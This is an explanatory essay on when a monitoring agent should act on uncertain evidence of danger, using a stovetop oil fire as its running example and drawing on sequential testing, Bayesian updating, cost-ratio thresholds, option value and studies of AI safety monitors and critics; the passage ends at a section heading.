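# When an AI agent should act on uncertain evidence of danger and when it should keep observing

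## From seeing a danger to acting on it

An agent that watches for danger must repeatedly decide whether to act on the evidence it has or look again. The agent may be a nurse, a driver, a smoke alarm or a program that reads server logs. It may respond to a danger that isn't there if it acts early, or respond too late if it waits for better evidence. Statisticians call this a sequential decision problem: observations arrive one at a time, and after each one the agent either acts or keeps observing. Sequential testing and quickest change detection, two bodies of theory from the middle of the twentieth century, deal with this problem. The question has come up again with AI models that can watch video. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested 13 such models as always-on safety monitors for driving, healthcare, daily life and industry.

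### A pan on the stove

Suppose a camera monitors a pan of oil on an electric stove. The cook turns the burner to its highest setting and walks out. Cooking is the leading cause of reported home fires in the United States, according to the National Fire Protection Association's *Cooking Fire Facts and Figures* (2025). *The Character of Residential Cooktop Fires* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) identifies unattended equipment as the main cause of cooking fires, accounting for 31% of the fires and 44% of the deaths in them.

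Researchers have timed the stages before a pan catches fire. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Johnsson and Zarzecki (2017), in *Using Photoelectric Smoke Detection to Warn of Pre-Ignition Conditions*, heated oil and bacon in a mock-up kitchen until they caught fire. In the first test with canola oil, flames appeared 9 minutes and 17 seconds after the burner was turned on. Ngai, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Finding the Signal from the Smoke*, trained a model to predict ignition from video of 30 full-scale kitchen experiments. In their videos, smoke is barely visible 120 seconds before ignition. They labelled the footage "Danger" from 60 seconds before ignition and discarded the last 30 seconds, because by then the pan is so hot that the oil will ignite even if someone cuts the power.

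The timeline below applies those intervals to the canola test. The times in the middle are approximate because the two studies used different pans and burners. The moment of commitment is invented.

| Moment | Clock | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 0:00 | The cook leaves oil over a burner on high |
| First visible sign | about 7:17 | A camera begins to pick up smoke |
| Point of sufficient evidence | about 8:17 | The smoke so far justifies cutting the power |
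| Commitment | 8:25 | The monitor cuts the power |
| Last moment at which acting helps | about 8:47 | From now on the oil ignites even with the power off |
| Harm | 9:17 | The oil ignites |

*Onset* is the moment the danger begins, which here is more than seven minutes before the camera shows any useful evidence. *Commitment* is the moment the agent takes a consequential action on its evidence. The time between the two is the *detection delay*. It is 8 minutes and 25 seconds in this case, and an agent relying on the camera could not have avoided most of it. A different sensor would shorten the delay. In the same canola test, the smoke detector near the stove went off at 6:09, about a minute before a camera would have shown much.

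The *lead time* is how long an action needs in order to prevent the harm. The table gives 30 seconds for cutting the power, which may be more than is needed. Johnsson and Zarzecki cite earlier tests in which the pan kept heating for only about 5 seconds after the power went off. Those tests used thin stainless steel pans, while most of the pans in the video study were cast iron, which holds more heat, and that could account for some of the gap. If the only available action is to call the cook back, the lead time grows by however long the cook takes to return. A cook who needs a minute must hear the warning by about 7:47, half a minute before the evidence justifies cutting the power. The warning may still be justified by then, because it is less disruptive than a ruined dinner and so needs less evidence. The *point of sufficient evidence* therefore has to be determined separately for each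 action.

This point is easy to confuse with onset, and terms vary in the literature. Zhao and colleagues mark a "risk start" in each video, defined as the earliest frame where visible evidence supports an actionable warning. That is much closer to the point of sufficient evidence than to onset. Their examples also show that a pan is a relatively slow danger. In one, an infant starts to climb a crib rail and falls about 8 seconds later. In another, a car ahead of a dashcam brakes, and a collision with a cyclist follows 1.5 seconds later.

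### Acting on nothing and acting too late

A *false action* is a commitment made when there is no danger. For a detector that can only raise alarms, it is a false alarm. Ordinary cooking can easily cause one. Johnsson and Zarzecki also fried hamburgers with someone attending the pan, and the smoke detector near the stove sounded in three of six runs.

A single needless alarm does little harm, but repeated ones can lead people to turn the alarm off. NIST warns that people with a nuisance alarm problem may deactivate the alarm and leave themselves exposed to a real fire. *Smoke Alarm Messages for Fire Safety Professionals*, from UL, the safety-testing organisation that writes the American smoke alarm standard, cites cooking as the leading source of the nuisance alarms that make people disable their detectors. It also reports that, among home fires in which a smoke alarm was present but did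 not operate, 46% involved missing or disconnected batteries. False alarms can therefore lead to missed fires later, and a designer who counts only the annoyance underestimates their harm.

The opposite error is to miss the danger or act on it too late. These count as one error because cutting the power at 9:00 does no more to prevent the fire than never cutting it.

A monitor that cuts the power at 2:00 prevents the fire, and this is not a false action because the danger is already real. But nothing observable at 2:00 distinguishes this pan from one that somebody is about to cook with, so the monitor will cut the power to every pan in the house. Zhao and colleagues score such a warning as a false alarm even when an accident follows, because the risk is not yet visible. Their scoring is stricter than the definition above, and it is a sensible way to stop a monitor from scoring well by warning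 about everything.

### Why accuracy on single frames is not enough

A monitor that is good enough at telling dangerous frames from safe ones might solve the problem of when to act. *Prevention of Cooktop Ignition Using Detection and Multi-Step Machine Learning Algorithms* (Tam, Fu and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier, a program that sorts each reading into a category, built to recognise the conditions that precede ignition. It used sixteen sensor signals from 60 cooking experiments, about 200,000 readings in all, and its overall accuracy was 96.9%.

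Suppose a similar system in a home cuts the stove's power the first time it classifies a reading as "danger". If it takes one reading a second and has the same 3.1% error rate during normal cooking, with independent errors, it will turn the stove off after 32 seconds on average, so nobody would keep it.

That figure is only an illustration, because real errors come in clumps, and it matters when the clumps occur. An error rate of 3.1% over 200,000 readings is about 6,200 errors, or roughly 100 per experiment. An accuracy of 96.9% doesn't show whether those errors fall in the early minutes, when the oil is barely warm and a correct reading a moment later would put things right, or just before it becomes too late for action to help.

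Evaluations of video monitors have run into the same problem. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (2026) argues for tracking a monitor's decisions over time instead of scoring one label per video. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave some warning at least a second before the accident in 93.6% of the dangerous videos, but its first warning came at the right time in only 30.8%.

What is missing is a way to add up readings, and a rule for when the total is large enough.

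### Adding up evidence

The adding up comes from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1 to 4 in favour of danger mean one chance of danger for every four of safety, a probability of 20%. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is its probability if there is danger, divided by its probability if there is none. Bayes' rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

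How likely a danger is after a warning sign depends heavily on how likely it was before. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives the example of an HIV screening test in a population where about 1 person in 100,000 has the virus. A positive result is about 500 times more probable for someone with HIV than for someone without it. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 100,000 by 500 gives odds of 1 to 200, so a person who tests positive still has less than a 1% chance of being infected. Fires are rare too, and a monitor that ignores this will greatly overestimate the chance of a fire when it first detects a little smoke.

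Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The *log-likelihood ratio* of an observation is the amount it adds to the log-odds, and the ratios for independent observations can be summed. According to Arbital, a given piece of evidence moves the log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting point, whereas the change in probability depends on the starting probability.

As a simple example, a monitor checks every second for a cue, such as a puff of smoke. The cue appears with probability 0.8 if there is danger and 0.2 if there isn't. A cue therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a second without one has a ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. On the log scale (natural logarithms throughout), a cue raises the total by ln 4, or 1.386, and the absence of one lowers it by the same amount.

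Because the steps are equal, a reading without a cue exactly cancels a reading with one. Only the number of *net cues* matters, which is the number of readings with a cue minus the number without. Four cues and one empty reading, in any order, make three net cues, which multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If the monitor starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 that this pan is on its way to a fire, three net cues raise the probability to only 6%, five to about 51%, and eight to 98.5%.

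While the danger is present, the log-odds rise by 1.386 in 80% of seconds and fall by 1.386 in the other 20%, so the average gain is 0.8 × 1.386 − 0.2 × 1.386 = 0.83 per second. This average is called the *information rate*, or Kullback-Leibler divergence. Eight net cues add 11.1 to the log-odds, so they take a little over 13 seconds on average to accumulate when there is danger. In a safe kitchen the log-odds drift the other way, falling by an average of 0.83 per second. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), describes this reversal of drift as the fundamental property on which detection methods build.

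Information rates vary widely. Xie and colleagues plot a stream of noisy measurements whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to spot by eye. The information rate there is 0.005 per measurement. At that rate, it would take about 2,200 measurements to collect as much information as the kitchen monitor gets in 13 seconds.

The sums assume that each second's reading is independent of the last, given that there is danger or given that there isn't. Real smoke lingers, so successive frames partly repeat each other, and adding them up as if they were independent overstates the strength of the evidence.

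### Rules for when to stop

A *stopping rule* is a rule for deciding whether to act now or observe again, using only the observations so far. One example is "Cut the power at the third cue in a row." "Cut the power 60 seconds before ignition" doesn't qualify, because nobody in the kitchen knows the ignition time until the oil is alight. Ngai and colleagues could label their footage by time before ignition only because they had already filmed the ignition.

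The table compares three crude stopping rules on the running example. The middle column assumes that the danger is present when the watch begins. The last column is the *mean time to false alarm*, the average wait before the rule commits when no danger ever comes.

| Commit at | Average wait under danger | Mean time to false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| the first cue | 1.25 seconds | 5 seconds |
| three cues in a row | 4.8 seconds | 155 seconds |
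| five cues in a row | 10.3 seconds | 65 minutes |

The monitor is the same in every row, with 80% accuracy on single readings. Changing only the rule takes it from useless to nearly tolerable. As the rule gets stricter, the delay grows slowly while false alarms quickly become rare, so waiting nine seconds longer makes the time between false alarms almost 800 times as long. With the pan, there is time to wait, because acting still helps for about 90 seconds after smoke first becomes visible. With the cyclist in front of the dashcam, there are only 1.5 seconds to act, so the five-cue rule would not help.

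Rules of this kind also discard evidence. An agent that sees four cues, a gap and four more cues has seven net cues, but under the five-in-a-row rule it still has not committed. Better rules use a running sum of log-likelihood ratios, but the right sum depends on what the agent is trying to find out.

### Already there, or just begun?

A monitor switched on in an unfamiliar kitchen must determine whether a danger is *already there*, and so present in every reading, or present in none. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test answers this question. Wald developed the theory during the Second World War to check the quality of military supplies, and thousands of wartime production facilities used it, according to the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*.

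A monitor that has watched the same kitchen for weeks has to decide whether a danger *has just begun*. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed a rule for this, now known as CUSUM, and in 1963 Albert Shiryaev published a theory of optimal detection. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) traces both back to the ideas of Wald and of Walter Shewhart, a pioneer of industrial quality control.

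The same readings can support opposite answers to the two questions. For example, suppose ten seconds without a cue are followed by ten seconds with one. If the danger was either there throughout or not at all, the readings cancel and leave the odds unchanged. If it may have begun partway through, the last ten readings favour "it began ten seconds ago" over "nothing has happened" by 4 to the power of 10, more than a million to one. Choosing the starting second after looking at the data inflates this ratio, but it is still above 50,000 when the starting time is spread evenly over all twenty seconds.

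The difference grows over longer stretches. In an hour of safe cooking, the monitor collects about 720 cues and 2,880 empty readings, a net count of minus 2,160. If the oil then begins to smoke, a monitor that keeps adding to that count will take another hour of danger just to get back to zero.

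## How sure an agent should be before it acts

Adding up the evidence gives an agent a probability that danger is present. How high that probability must be before the agent acts depends on how harmful it would be to act when there is no danger or fail to act when there is, and on whether the agent can look again first.

The simplest case is a single choice between acting now and never acting. Let p be the probability that the pan is on its way to a fire. Cutting the power is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and the mistake costs C_false, a ruined dinner. Leaving the power on is a mistake with probability p, and it costs C_miss, a kitchen fire. Cutting the power has the lower expected cost when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

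p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a fire is 99 times as bad as a ruined dinner, the threshold for acting is 1%. Suppose 0.1% of pans are on their way to a fire. One net cue from the kitchen monitor raises the probability to about 0.4%, and two raise it to about 1.6%, so the monitor acts after two. If a fire were only 9 times as bad, the threshold would be 10% and the monitor would need four net cues.

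A monitor that acts when the probability of a fire is 1.6% is wrong about 98 times in 100. Acting is still worthwhile at this ratio of harms, because the one or two fires it prevents in those 100 actions would be as bad as 156 ruined dinners, while its false alarms ruin about 98.

C_miss should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If cutting the power stops the fire only half the time, C_miss falls by half, the threshold rises to about 2%, and two net cues are no longer enough.

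### When another look is worth the delay

A monitor can usually delay its decision, because it will have another reading in a second. Suppose it has two net cues and can take one more reading before making a final decision. If that reading contained a cue, the probability of danger would rise to 6% and the monitor would cut the power. Otherwise, the probability would fall to 0.4% and the monitor would leave the power on.

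We can measure the losses in ruined dinners. If the pan is safe, the extra reading shows no danger 80% of the time and saves the dinner, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 0.984 = 0.79 dinners. If the pan is dangerous, the reading shows no danger 20% of the time and the monitor wrongly stands down, for an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.016 × 99 = 0.31 dinners. The net gain is 0.48 dinners, so the monitor should take the reading even though the 1.6% chance of danger is above the 1% threshold for acting.

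The option to wait raises the threshold for acting. Another look is useful only if some possible result would change what the agent does, so a monitor that can look once more without penalty should act at once only if an empty reading would still leave the probability above 1%. That requires a probability of 3.9% now, which in practice means three net cues.

Looks are seldom free, because the danger may get worse in the meantime. Let h be the chance that a real fire becomes unpreventable during the extra reading. Looking again then beats acting now only when:

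0.8 × (1 − p) > 99p × (0.2 + 0.8h)

The left side is the expected saving in safe kitchens, and the right side is the expected loss in dangerous ones. The threshold falls as h grows:

| Chance that one more reading makes the action too late | Threshold for acting now | Net cues needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 3 |
| 1 in 90 | 3.7% | 3 |
| 1 in 4 | 2.0% | 3 |
| 2 in 3 | 1.1% | 2 |
| 3 in 4 or more | 1.0% | 2 |

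The pan belongs in the second row. Acting helps for about 90 seconds after smoke becomes visible, so if the monitor doesn't know how much of that time has passed, each one-second reading carries a risk of roughly 1 in 90 that the chance to act will pass. The cyclist in front of the dashcam belongs in the fourth row because a one-second reading uses two thirds of the 1.5 seconds available. With the same costs and two net cues in each case, the kitchen monitor should look again, but the car should brake. In many dangers h also rises over time, so the threshold falls as a deadline nears.

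An agent that looks only one reading ahead underestimates the value of waiting. After three net cues, one more reading seems worthless, because even an empty one would leave the probability at 1.6% and the monitor would act anyway. But two empty readings in a row would lower it to 0.4%. Waiting for up to two more readings, and acting at the first cue, is worth 0.36 dinners if delay does no harm, and it is still better than acting at once as long as h is below about 5%. The kitchen monitor should therefore keep looking even when the probability is 6%, whereas a monitor that plans only one reading ahead would already have cut the power.

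### Actions and harms that cannot be undone

The extra look was valuable because cutting the power by mistake would ruin the dinner, and the monitor could not reverse that. If it could undo a mistaken shutoff without any loss, it would cut the power first and look afterwards.

In the 1970s, economists studying land use worked out the value of waiting before an irreversible action. The founding papers were *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restated the model in its simplest form, in which a planner can develop a valley now or leave it alone and decide again next period. Development is permanent, and the planner will know its value by next period.

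Suppose development brings a benefit of 5 this period. Next period it will be worth either 100 more than preservation or 80 less, with equal probability. Developing now has an expected value of 5 + 10 = 15, so a planner who considers only now or never will build. A planner who waits to learn which case holds will build only in the good one, which gives an expected value of 50. Without new information, waiting would be worth only 10. Arrow and Fisher called the difference between 50 and 10 *quasi-option value*. In general, it is the expected value of the best choice made after learning, minus the value of the best choice made on expectations alone. It can't be negative, and it doesn't depend on the planner being risk-averse.

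In 1994 Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for firms deciding whether to sink money into a project, such as a factory, when the price of its product may rise or fall. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013), following an earlier correction by Mensink and Requate, shows that the two option values differ, although Fisher had argued that they are equivalent. In the valley example, Dixit and Pindyck's value is 35, the gain from waiting over the best now-or-never choice (50 − 15). Under Traeger's exact rule for acting now, the project's now-or-never value must exceed the value of learning plus the value of simply being able to build later. Here 15 is less than 40 + 10, so the planner should wait.

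Fisher stresses that postponing has this value only because the decision maker learns by waiting. A kitchen monitor with a fogged lens gets no new information from another reading, so it has no reason to require a probability above 1% before acting.

Harm that cannot be undone is a reason to act sooner. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes both this effect and the opposite one in climate policy. Money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, which favours waiting for better information. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, so acting early has what Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit". Both effects are stronger when there is more uncertainty and when it will be resolved sooner.

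*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) models a choice in which both the cost of acting and the damage from waiting are hard to reverse. The damage done by each unit of a pollutant fluctuates at random, and society can pay a one-time sunk cost to stop emitting. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, society should pay as soon as the expected damage avoided equals the cost. Under uncertainty, it should wait until the damage reaches γ/(γ − 1) times that break-even level, where γ is a number above 1 that shrinks as the uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend in the damage and fluctuations of 20% a year, γ is 2, so society should wait until the damage is twice the break-even level. With fluctuations of 40%, the multiple is 3.7.

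In this model, the pollutant's permanence matters because it changes the break-even level. If the pollutant never decays, rather than decaying at 4% a year, each unit does twice as much damage in present-value terms, and the break-even level falls by half. With fluctuations of 20%, that exactly cancels the doubling due to sunk costs. With other numbers, either effect can be larger. Kolstad (1996) also finds an ambiguous net effect in the two-period model of *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*. Sims reports in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the effect of sunk costs is often larger, but that finding is about environmental policy, where the harm usually builds up over decades.

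The kitchen example above includes both kinds of irreversibility, since the monitor can't undo a ruined dinner or a burnt kitchen. The threshold for acting depends on whether evidence arrives faster than the chance to prevent the fire disappears. If it does, the threshold is close to 3.9%. If it doesn't, the threshold falls to 1% but no lower. Calling a harm irreversible doesn't by itself justify acting on weaker evidence than the cost ratio requires.

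Making the action reversible lowers the threshold further. If the cook can restore the power with one button, and a false cut does only a fifth as much harm as losing a dinner, the now-or-never threshold falls to 0.2% and one net cue is enough. But an agent can't undo a message it has sent or a report it has made to the police.

### Partial actions

An agent can often take a smaller step than its full response. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes a precautionary principle of this kind for law and policy, which calls for paying a premium to keep an irreversible loss avoidable while new information comes in.

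Suppose the monitor can also sound a warning. A needless warning costs a tenth of a ruined dinner. A warning about a real fire works 60% of the time, because the cook may be out of earshot. The table gives the expected cost of each action in ruined dinners, if the monitor has to choose on the spot:

| Net cues | Probability of danger | Do nothing | Warn | Cut the power | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
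| 0 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1.00 | Do nothing |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 1.00 | Warn |
| 2 | 1.6% | 1.56 | 0.72 | 0.98 | Warn |
| 3 | 6.0% | 5.96 | 2.48 | 0.94 | Cut the power |

The monitor now responds earlier than before, after one net cue, but cuts the power later. The warning already deals with most of the fires, so cutting the power prevents fewer additional ones, and the threshold for doing so rises from 1% to 2.2%. An agent that can only take drastic action or do nothing will therefore take drastic action more often than it would if it also had a milder option.

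Other partial actions change the timing. Turning the burner down slows the heating, which lowers h and makes it less risky to keep looking. A driver who lifts off the accelerator gets the same benefit. Moving a foot over the brake pedal doesn't change the car's speed, but it shortens the lead time, so the last useful moment to brake comes later.

The monitor can gather more evidence by asking the cook, "Are you watching this pan?" Even a perfectly reliable answer can't be worth more than the expected loss from the best action without it, which is 0.10 dinners before any cue and 0.72 after two net cues. If the question causes annoyance equivalent to a fifth of a dinner, it may well be worth asking once there is some smoke, but the monitor shouldn't ask it about every pan.

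### Paying for a better look

*Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (Szczecina, 2026) simulates 50 agents searching for 150 pieces of food among 20 stationary predators. Agents die if they touch a predator or run out of energy. Each agent gets a noisy label, "food" or "predator", and a noisy measurement, and combines them using Bayes' rule. "Blind" agents act on whichever answer is more probable. "Skeptical" agents act only if one answer is at least 65% probable and otherwise take a random step. "Verify" agents use the same threshold, but when neither answer reaches it, they stand still and use energy to get a clearer reading.

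When at most 10% of the labels were wrong, all three kinds of agent survived for about 700 of the 750 steps. With half the labels wrong, the blind agents lasted only about 200 steps. The verify agents survived longest at every noise level. Looking takes time and energy, so more of them starved as the noise increased, but on average they still ate more than the others because they lived longer. In a harsher version, predators passed for food up to 75% of the time, and the skeptical agents did about as badly as the blind ones. Refusing to act on weak evidence therefore helped little without a way to get better evidence.

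Szczecina set these policies by hand, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would learn to verify. The 65% threshold also doesn't reflect how much worse one mistake is than the other. An agent that approaches a predator dies, while one that avoids food misses one meal. Under the cost-ratio rule, the agent would need to be much more than 65% sure that something is food before approaching it, and could escape when much less than 65% sure that it is a predator.

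A stricter rule is to act only if the action would be safe in every situation that is plausible given the evidence. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes this rule for AI agents that act on stored memories. In its example, an agent has a note saying that a directory holds temporary files and can be deleted, but someone may have started using the directory for shared results since the note was written. The agent lists the plausible states of the world and deletes the files only if that is safe in all of them. Otherwise, it looks for an easy check, such as finding out who owns the directory, that would rule out the states in which deletion does harm. If no check is worth making, it defers, passes the decision to someone else or gives up.

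The list of plausible states is calibrated to contain the true state at least 95% of the time, which caps unsafe actions at 5%. In simulation, an agent that acted on the single most plausible state did something unsafe in 41.2% of cases. When the agent could make no checks, the new rule cut this to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 44.7% of its tasks. With up to two checks per task, it completed 97.4% and acted unsafely in 2.6%.

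Most of that gain came from making any check at all. An agent that made one randomly chosen check and then acted on its best guess completed 95.2% of the tasks and acted unsafely in 4.8%. The simulator's checks never give a wrong answer, and each case has only three to six possible states. The cap fails if the true state is missing from the list of possible states. When Akewar and Ranjan left it off the list in about 10% of cases, the rate of unsafe actions rose to 10.1%.

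The rule suits agents whose own actions are the main danger, because deferring is then usually harmless. It works badly in the kitchen example, where deferring leaves the power on. That could burn the kitchen, while cutting the power could ruin a dinner, so neither choice is safe in every plausible state. Comparing the possible harms at least lets the agent choose between two risky options.

### Why a good predictor can still do harm

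To apply the cost-ratio rule, an agent needs to know what its action will do as well as how likely the danger is. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) shows how much damage an agent can do when it knows only the probability.

A small language model, trained as a "critic", watched an AI agent at work and predicted whether the agent would fail its task. On tasks it hadn't seen in training, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen failing case a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time. Whenever it put the probability of failure above 60%, it intervened, up to three times per task. In one version, it undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. In another, it let the action stand and added a warning that the agent might be about to fail.

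The researchers ran three agents with and without the critic on two question sets, HotPotQA and GAIA, and on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores. They tried both kinds of intervention, each with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence. The table compares each agent's success rate without the critic to its rate under the *best* of those four settings.

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
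|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

The critic did not improve any agent's results on either set of questions, and it made MiniMax's much worse. The gains on the household chores were small, and only Qwen's was statistically significant.

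The explanation is simple accounting. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails alone, r the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate changes by p × r − (1 − p) × d, so the critic helps only if:

p > d / (r + d)

This is the same cost-ratio threshold, with spoiled successes in place of false actions and rescued failures in place of averted harm. In one run of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen failed 42 without the critic. The critic rescued 7 of those failures (r = 17%) and spoiled 11 of the 58 successes (d = 19%). At those rates, the critic would help overall only if the agent failed more than 53% of its tasks on its own.

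Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring r and d in a small trial before installing such a critic. On the household chores, their 50-task trial gave r = 12% and d = 56%, for a threshold of 82%. Qwen failed 89% of those tasks, so they predicted a gain, and the full test confirmed it. The estimate was fragile, though, because an agent that succeeds on only one task in ten leaves very few successes from which to measure d.

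The agent had got all the spoiled tasks right at its first or second step. Asked which star of *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*, Qwen had the answer immediately, but the critic interrupted. Qwen then began searching, which triggered more interruptions, and it ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of tasks on which MiniMax gave no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

Better prediction would have helped only a little, because the interventions rarely fixed a failing run. Interrupting Qwen at random steps, as often as the critic did, gave a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% for the critic in the same test. If the critic had identified exactly which HotPotQA tasks would fail and left the others alone, success rates would have risen by only 4 to 8 points. Similarly, a monitor that recognises every dangerous pan is of little use if it can only give a warning that the cook can't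 hear.

### When people stop responding

Repeated false alarms can make a useful warning ineffective. A monitor that warns after one net cue follows the cost-ratio rule correctly, yet more than 99% of its warnings are false. A cook who has heard dozens of them has good reason to expect the next one to be false too, and may disconnect the monitor.

C_false should include the later harm. Suppose one false warning in 50 leads the cook to disconnect the monitor, and a monitor left in place has a 1 in 10 chance of preventing a fire later on. Disconnecting it then means an average loss of 9.9 dinners, so each false warning adds 0.2 dinners of expected later harm to the 0.1 for annoyance. This triples C_false and raises the threshold for warning from 0.17% to 0.5%, so the monitor should wait for a second net cue.

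Cooks may also leave the monitor connected but stop responding to its warnings. Suppose warnings prevent 20% of fires instead of 60%. A warning is then worth giving only when the chance of fire is above 0.5%, because it achieves less. Cutting the power becomes worthwhile at 1.1% instead of 2.2%, because the monitor can no longer rely on the cook. One net cue gives a 0.4% chance of fire and two give 1.6%, so neither falls between 0.5% and 1.1%, where a warning is the best choice. The monitor stays silent after one net cue and cuts the power after two.

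## Testing whether a danger is present

In the examples so far, the kitchen monitor could take one or two more readings before it had to decide. A monitor with no limit on its readings needs a rule for when to stop. Wald's sequential probability ratio test is such a rule for cases where the danger is present during all of the readings or none of them.

The test grew out of a wartime problem in the US Navy, according to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a lecture in an online economics course. The standard way to compare two projectile designs was to fire a set number of paired rounds, say 1,000, and then count how many each design had won. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer might see after a few hundred rounds that the rest were unnecessary. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, then analysts at Columbia University, couldn't fully solve the problem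 and took it to Wald, who published the solution in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

### The running sum and its two boundaries

The test works as follows:

1. Choose an upper and a lower boundary, and start a running sum at zero.
2. Take a reading and add its log-likelihood ratio to the sum.
3. If the sum has reached the upper boundary, stop and commit. If it has reached the lower boundary, stop and conclude that there is no danger. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

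Each reading moves the kitchen monitor's sum up or down by 1.386, so it is easier to count net cues, which are the readings with a cue minus the readings without one. Suppose the boundaries are at 4 and −4. If the readings are cue, cue, nothing, cue, cue, cue, the count goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, and the monitor cuts the power at the sixth reading.

Let α be the probability of acting when there is no danger, and β the probability of standing down when there is one. Every stream of readings that ends at the upper boundary is 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 times as probable under danger as without it. Together, those streams have probability 1 − β under danger and α without it, so 1 − β = 256α. The same argument at the lower boundary gives 1 − α = 256β. Solving the two equations gives α = β = 1/257, or about 0.4%.

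A designer usually starts from the error rates and needs the boundaries. Wald's approximations reverse the calculation:

upper boundary = ln((1 − β) / α)

lower boundary = ln(β / (1 − α))

These boundary formulas are exact only if the sum always lands on a boundary. Usually it jumps past, so the test collects more evidence than the target error rates require. If the kitchen monitor is allowed a 1% rate for each type of error, the formula puts the boundaries at ln 99 = 4.6, or 3.3 net cues. The monitor counts whole cues, so it stops at four and errs only 0.4% of the time. QuantEcon simulated 20,000 tests with targets of 5% for false positives and 10% for misses, and the actual rates were 1.2% and 2.2%. Wald argued that the approximations could not raise either error rate appreciably, and that their only real drawback was some extra observations.

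### How many readings the test needs

Wald's identity gives the average length of the test. When readings are independent and the average length is finite, the average final sum equals the average number of readings times the average gain per reading. When danger is present, the kitchen test ends at plus four with probability 256/257 and at minus four with probability 1/257, which averages 3.97 net cues. Each reading gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 net cues. The test therefore takes 3.97 / 0.6 = 6.6 readings on average, and by symmetry it takes just as long in a safe kitchen.

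The alternative is to fix the number of readings in advance and go with the majority. A vote over 15 readings is wrong in a safe kitchen if at least eight show a cue, and each does so with probability 0.2:

P(8 or more cues) = Σ C(15, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(15 − k), for k from 8 to 15

The sum is 0.0042, or 1 in 236, so the vote is slightly less accurate than Wald's test and needs more than twice as many readings. Stopping the vote as soon as eight readings agree gives the same verdicts after about 10 readings on average, which is still 1.5 times as many as Wald's test needs.

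| Boundaries, in net cues | Error rate | Average readings | Fixed vote of closest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 17 | 2.9 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 in 65 | 4.8 | 11 |
| 4 | 1 in 257 | 6.6 | 15 |
| 8 | 1 in 65,537 | 13.3 | 39 |

The sequential test saves readings because most streams become clear early. With boundaries at four, 41% of tests end after four readings, 90% end within ten, and about 3% run past 15. A fixed vote has to be long enough for the streams that are slow to become clear, so the monitor takes that many readings every time.

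Sequential testing saves less when cues are weaker and error targets are more lenient. MIT course notes titled *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) include an exercise in which a cue appears with probability 2/3 under one hypothesis and 1/3 under the other. A fixed sample needs 23 readings to keep both error rates to 5%. A sequential test that stops when readings with the cue outnumber those without it by five, or the reverse, errs once in 33 tests and takes about 14 readings on average.

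### Why no other test is faster on average

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test whose two error rates are no higher than those of the sequential probability ratio test needs at least as many readings on average, whether or not there is danger. The MIT notes describe this as "unexpectedly strong", since it means that such a test can't be faster in safe cases even if it is slower in dangerous ones.

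The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly how probable each reading is when danger is present and when it is absent. It also assumes that the readings are independent and all come from the same distribution. The theorem covers only the average length of a run, so another test's longest run may well be shorter.

The error rate of 1 in 257 assumes that the cues are independent. If the camera delivered every frame twice, four net cues would contain only two independent ones, and the error rate would rise to 1 in 17. An agent that knows how its readings depend on one another can correct for this by using likelihood ratios that account for the dependence. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, cites a 1981 proof by Lai that the test is still close to optimal in this case when the tolerated errors are small, provided the average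 evidence per reading settles to a steady value.

### Setting the boundaries from costs

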